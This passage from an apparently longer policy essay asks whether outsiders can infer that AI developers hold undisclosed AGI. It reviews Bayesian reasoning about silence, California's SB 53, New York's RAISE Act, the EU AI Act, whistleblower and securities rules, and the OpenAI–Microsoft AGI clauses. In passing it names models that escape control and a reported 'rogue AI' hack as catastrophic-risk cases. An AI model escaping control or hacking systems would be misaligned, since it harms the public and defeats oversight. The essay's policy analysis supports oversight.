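Even 2.7 may be too high, because the items aren't fully independent. The valuation, Meta's interest and Nvidia's investment all partly reflect Sutskever's reputation, so multiplying their ratios may count that reputation more than once.

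A breakthrough is also a long way from a finished AGI. A company whose research had just become worth scaling, and which needed ten times as much computing power to scale it, was probably at the beginning of a large project. If a breakthrough at SSI would have a 5% chance of having already led to AGI, the probability that SSI has AGI is about 1%. Nvidia's investment makes it more likely that SSI has found a promising method, but SSI's stated reason for wanting the money makes it less likely that the work was already finished.

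## What disclosure rules and contracts change

If the law required every developer to report an advanced system, and developers obeyed, silence would be much stronger evidence than it is now that a developer had no such system. In the opening example, an outsider gave a laboratory a 10% chance of having one. Suppose that under a reporting duty, a laboratory with an advanced system would stay silent only 5% of the time, while a laboratory without one would always stay silent. Silence would then lower the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 0.6%.

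The 5% figure depends on the rule covering the system, the developer obeying it, and the report reaching whoever is drawing the inference. Suppose the rule has an 80% chance of covering the system, the developer has a 90% chance of obeying, and no developer would speak voluntarily. An official who receives the reports would learn of 72% of advanced systems, so hearing nothing would lower the official's estimate from 10% to 3%. If only one report in twenty became public, everyone else would learn of 3.6% of advanced systems, and hearing nothing would lower their estimate only to 9.7%.

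### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came into force in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a general framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models its own staff use. It must also publish a report on each new model when deploying it. But "deploy" here means making a model available to a third party, so a purely internal model needs no public report. For internal use, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials who need to know may read these summaries,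 and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

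The summaries are about danger, which isn't quite the same as capability. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control. A developer with AGI could conclude that its safeguards made such an incident unlikely, and send officials a summary from which they couldn't tell that it had AGI.

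A start-up without revenue, such as SSI, doesn't have to send California summaries about its internal models, however capable they are. Nvidia's revenue would count towards the $500 million only if Nvidia controlled SSI. If SSI had started training a model above the computing threshold, it would have to report critical safety incidents and couldn't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't otherwise make SSI's silence more informative.

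The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign state had copied its AGI. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also didn't cover the summer's OpenAI hack, an omission that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. The public still learned of the hack, though not because of SB 53.

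### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will send summaries about internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) exempts these summaries from public records requests, as California's law does.

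New York is stricter in some ways. Developers need the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than every three months, and they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register every two years. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that registration shows officials which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies have.

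The same paper criticises both states for requesting summaries instead of the underlying test results, and for having no independent way to check the summaries. According to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, under a law signed on July 6. An auditor might notice a model that a summary left out, but wouldn't necessarily be looking for undisclosed systems.

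*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. It also argues that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

There is no comparable federal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the president's June 2026 order as a voluntary arrangement for companies to show models to the government before release. Congress might override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports on a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it. If it passed, what readers could infer from a developer's silence would depend on what the federal rules required instead.

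### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats models separately from *systems*, which are working products built around a model. It applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but to general-purpose models only once the company places them on the market. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, a company that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

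*Internal Deployment Gaps* concludes that this route would cover most internal models used for real work in the EU. It argues that the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research shouldn't extend to speeding up the development of commercial models. This reading is untested, and an American company whose staff use a model only in California could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

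The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has a similar weakness. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they don't have to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model's capabilities until they place the model on the market. Before then, the office mainly gets a high-level description of their safety procedures.

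Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. That broader reading would help a regulator who already knew about an internal model and wanted to act. It is less useful for interpreting silence, because a company that reads the word narrowly can honestly believe it has nothing to report.

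| Rule | Does it reach models used only internally? | Who receives the report? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Yes, if the developer is large | California's Office of Emergency Services | A general framework, but no report on the model |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the developer is large | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same as in California |
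| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the company uses the model in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office | Very little about a particular internal model |

Even a regulator who receives every report will learn about some systems late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 30 days before the leak. If reports are due every three months, there is only about a one in three chance that a deadline falls within a 30-day period of secrecy.

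Internal models can also change gradually, with no launch to prompt a new assessment. Under all three sets of rules, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to matter. If it ignores any improvement below 5%, ten successive improvements of 4% each will make a model 48% better without triggering a new assessment.

### Whistleblowers

*Internal Deployment Gaps* argues that employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations involving internal models. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

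These provisions don't protect an engineer who tells a newspaper that the company has AGI. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the committee's analysis notes that contractors lost their protection. California separately protects employees who report violations of other laws, but building AGI in secret isn't itself illegal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

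Even a successful report might tell the public little. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information from these reports each year. A sudden rise in their number would suggest that something had worried safety staff, but outsiders wouldn't know at which company. The law probably makes officials more likely to hear about a dangerous secret system without telling investors or journalists much.

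### What a listed company has to tell investors

Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, so it has duties to investors that a private company like SSI doesn't. An American listed company has to file annual and quarterly reports and announce certain events within about four business days. Finishing a new model isn't one of those events, but a serious cyberattack is, so Anthropic might have to tell investors about stolen weights even if it didn't have to tell California.

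A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A 10% chance that an internal model would double a company's value would probably be material. But a company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material.

The leading case is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which Basic, an industrial supplier, had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. The Supreme Court held that false denials could be unlawful, but that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. It also acknowledged that "no comment" can reveal the secret if a company denies every false rumour and declines to comment only on true ones. Similarly, if a laboratory truthfully denies having AGI until it builds it,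 switching to "no comment" could reveal that it has succeeded.

Nasdaq's rules call for companies to disclose material information promptly. They allow a delay if the company can keep the matter confidential and an announcement would harm its business, and a company with a valuable unreleased model could often make that argument. Rumours or unusual trading can force it to disclose the information sooner.

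Securities law is stricter about half-truths than about silence. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for reporting that its risks hadn't materially changed when it had already discovered a serious privacy flaw. Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress could be misleading in the same way if it had already met that definition, so the warning is some evidence that Anthropic didn't believe it had when it filed the document.

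A listed company that falsely claimed to have AGI could face lawsuits, which should make its claims more credible than a private start-up's. However, American courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts, reasoning that no sensible investor would rely on such statements. An executive who announces AGI without defining it may therefore be safer from a lawsuit than one who announces a specific test score.

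### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle by contract when AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, excluding AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, even though OpenAI would gain from declaring it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room for argument about "most" and "outperform".

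In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor substitute. A narrow product with a billion paying users might meet the definition, while a secret AGI used only for AI research would earn no profit.

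OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. In their announcement, the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

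The panel was a sensible safeguard against a premature claim. According to press reports, Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI $4 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion. A claim that persuaded independent experts despite Microsoft's strong incentive to dispute it would have been far better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview. But the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not have identified an AGI that OpenAI chose to keep secret.

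*Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts that the companies revised the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030 regardless of how far its technology had progressed, so it no longer had that financial reason to declare AGI. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a further revision, in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. The payments didn't depend on whether Greg Brockman was right when he told reporters in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

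The two companies were rich, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, yet in seven years they never published a test for AGI that an outsider could apply. Their task was unusually difficult because each would gain from a different answer, but a law that required developers to report "AGI" would also face the problem of defining it. Such a law would probably work better if it named specific measures of capability, such as scores on set tests or the share of research that AI does without human help.

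### Proposals for public reporting

In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy writer wary of heavy AI regulation, proposed in TIME that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model they are still developing. Developers wouldn't have to explain how they achieved it. The two also called for whistleblower protection and wanted developers to publish the goals and behaviour they were training models to have, along with their arguments that the models were safe.

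Kokotajlo made more specific suggestions in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally. It would also keep its safety case up to date and open to comment. This document explains why the company believes it isn't endangering the public, and employees could criticise it publicly without asking for approval.

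The access requirement would do the most to end secrecy. If ten thousand researchers each had an independent 0.1% chance per month of revealing what a model could do, the chance that all of them would keep quiet for a month would be about one in 22,000. A public list of scores would be easier to evade, because a company could skip a test it expected its model to pass.

Regular reports would help with this, especially if a company had to file one even when it had nothing new. For example, it could be required to state each month that none of its internal models exceeds the company's last published scores. A company hiding a better model would then have to lie or miss a deadline, and outsiders would notice the missed deadline.

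Public disclosure could help rivals, especially smaller companies without spies, and publishing scores without methods would only partly solve this problem. Stix and colleagues suggest sharing details of a system's capabilities and safety measures only with selected people, such as cleared staff and government agencies, before internal deployment. This would protect commercial secrets better, but the public would still have to trust what officials said or did.

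Reports could also help thieves by revealing which company has the best model and by giving them another place to steal information from. That is a good reason to limit who can read the technical details, as California and New York do, but a weaker reason to hide test scores, which don't help anyone copy the weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps* adds that other industries manage a similar conflict. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to regulators before testing a product on people.

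Writing reports would probably be a small burden for the largest companies. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Giving ten thousand researchers access to every internal model would take much more staff time, as well as computing power that the company could have used for research. Kokotajlo thinks the extra scrutiny would be worth it. The burden would be heavier for a start-up, but exempting start-ups would leave out the companies whose silence is hardest to interpret.

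Vague thresholds are harder to fix. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. *Internal Deployment Gaps* compares two alternatives. The rules could apply when a model does important work that the company relies on. This would target the right systems, but officials would depend on the company's own description of what those systems do. The rules could instead apply once a model has used a fixed amount of computing power to produce its answers. Officials could check that more easily, but it would cover some harmless models that staff use constantly and miss a dangerous one that a small team uses sparingly.
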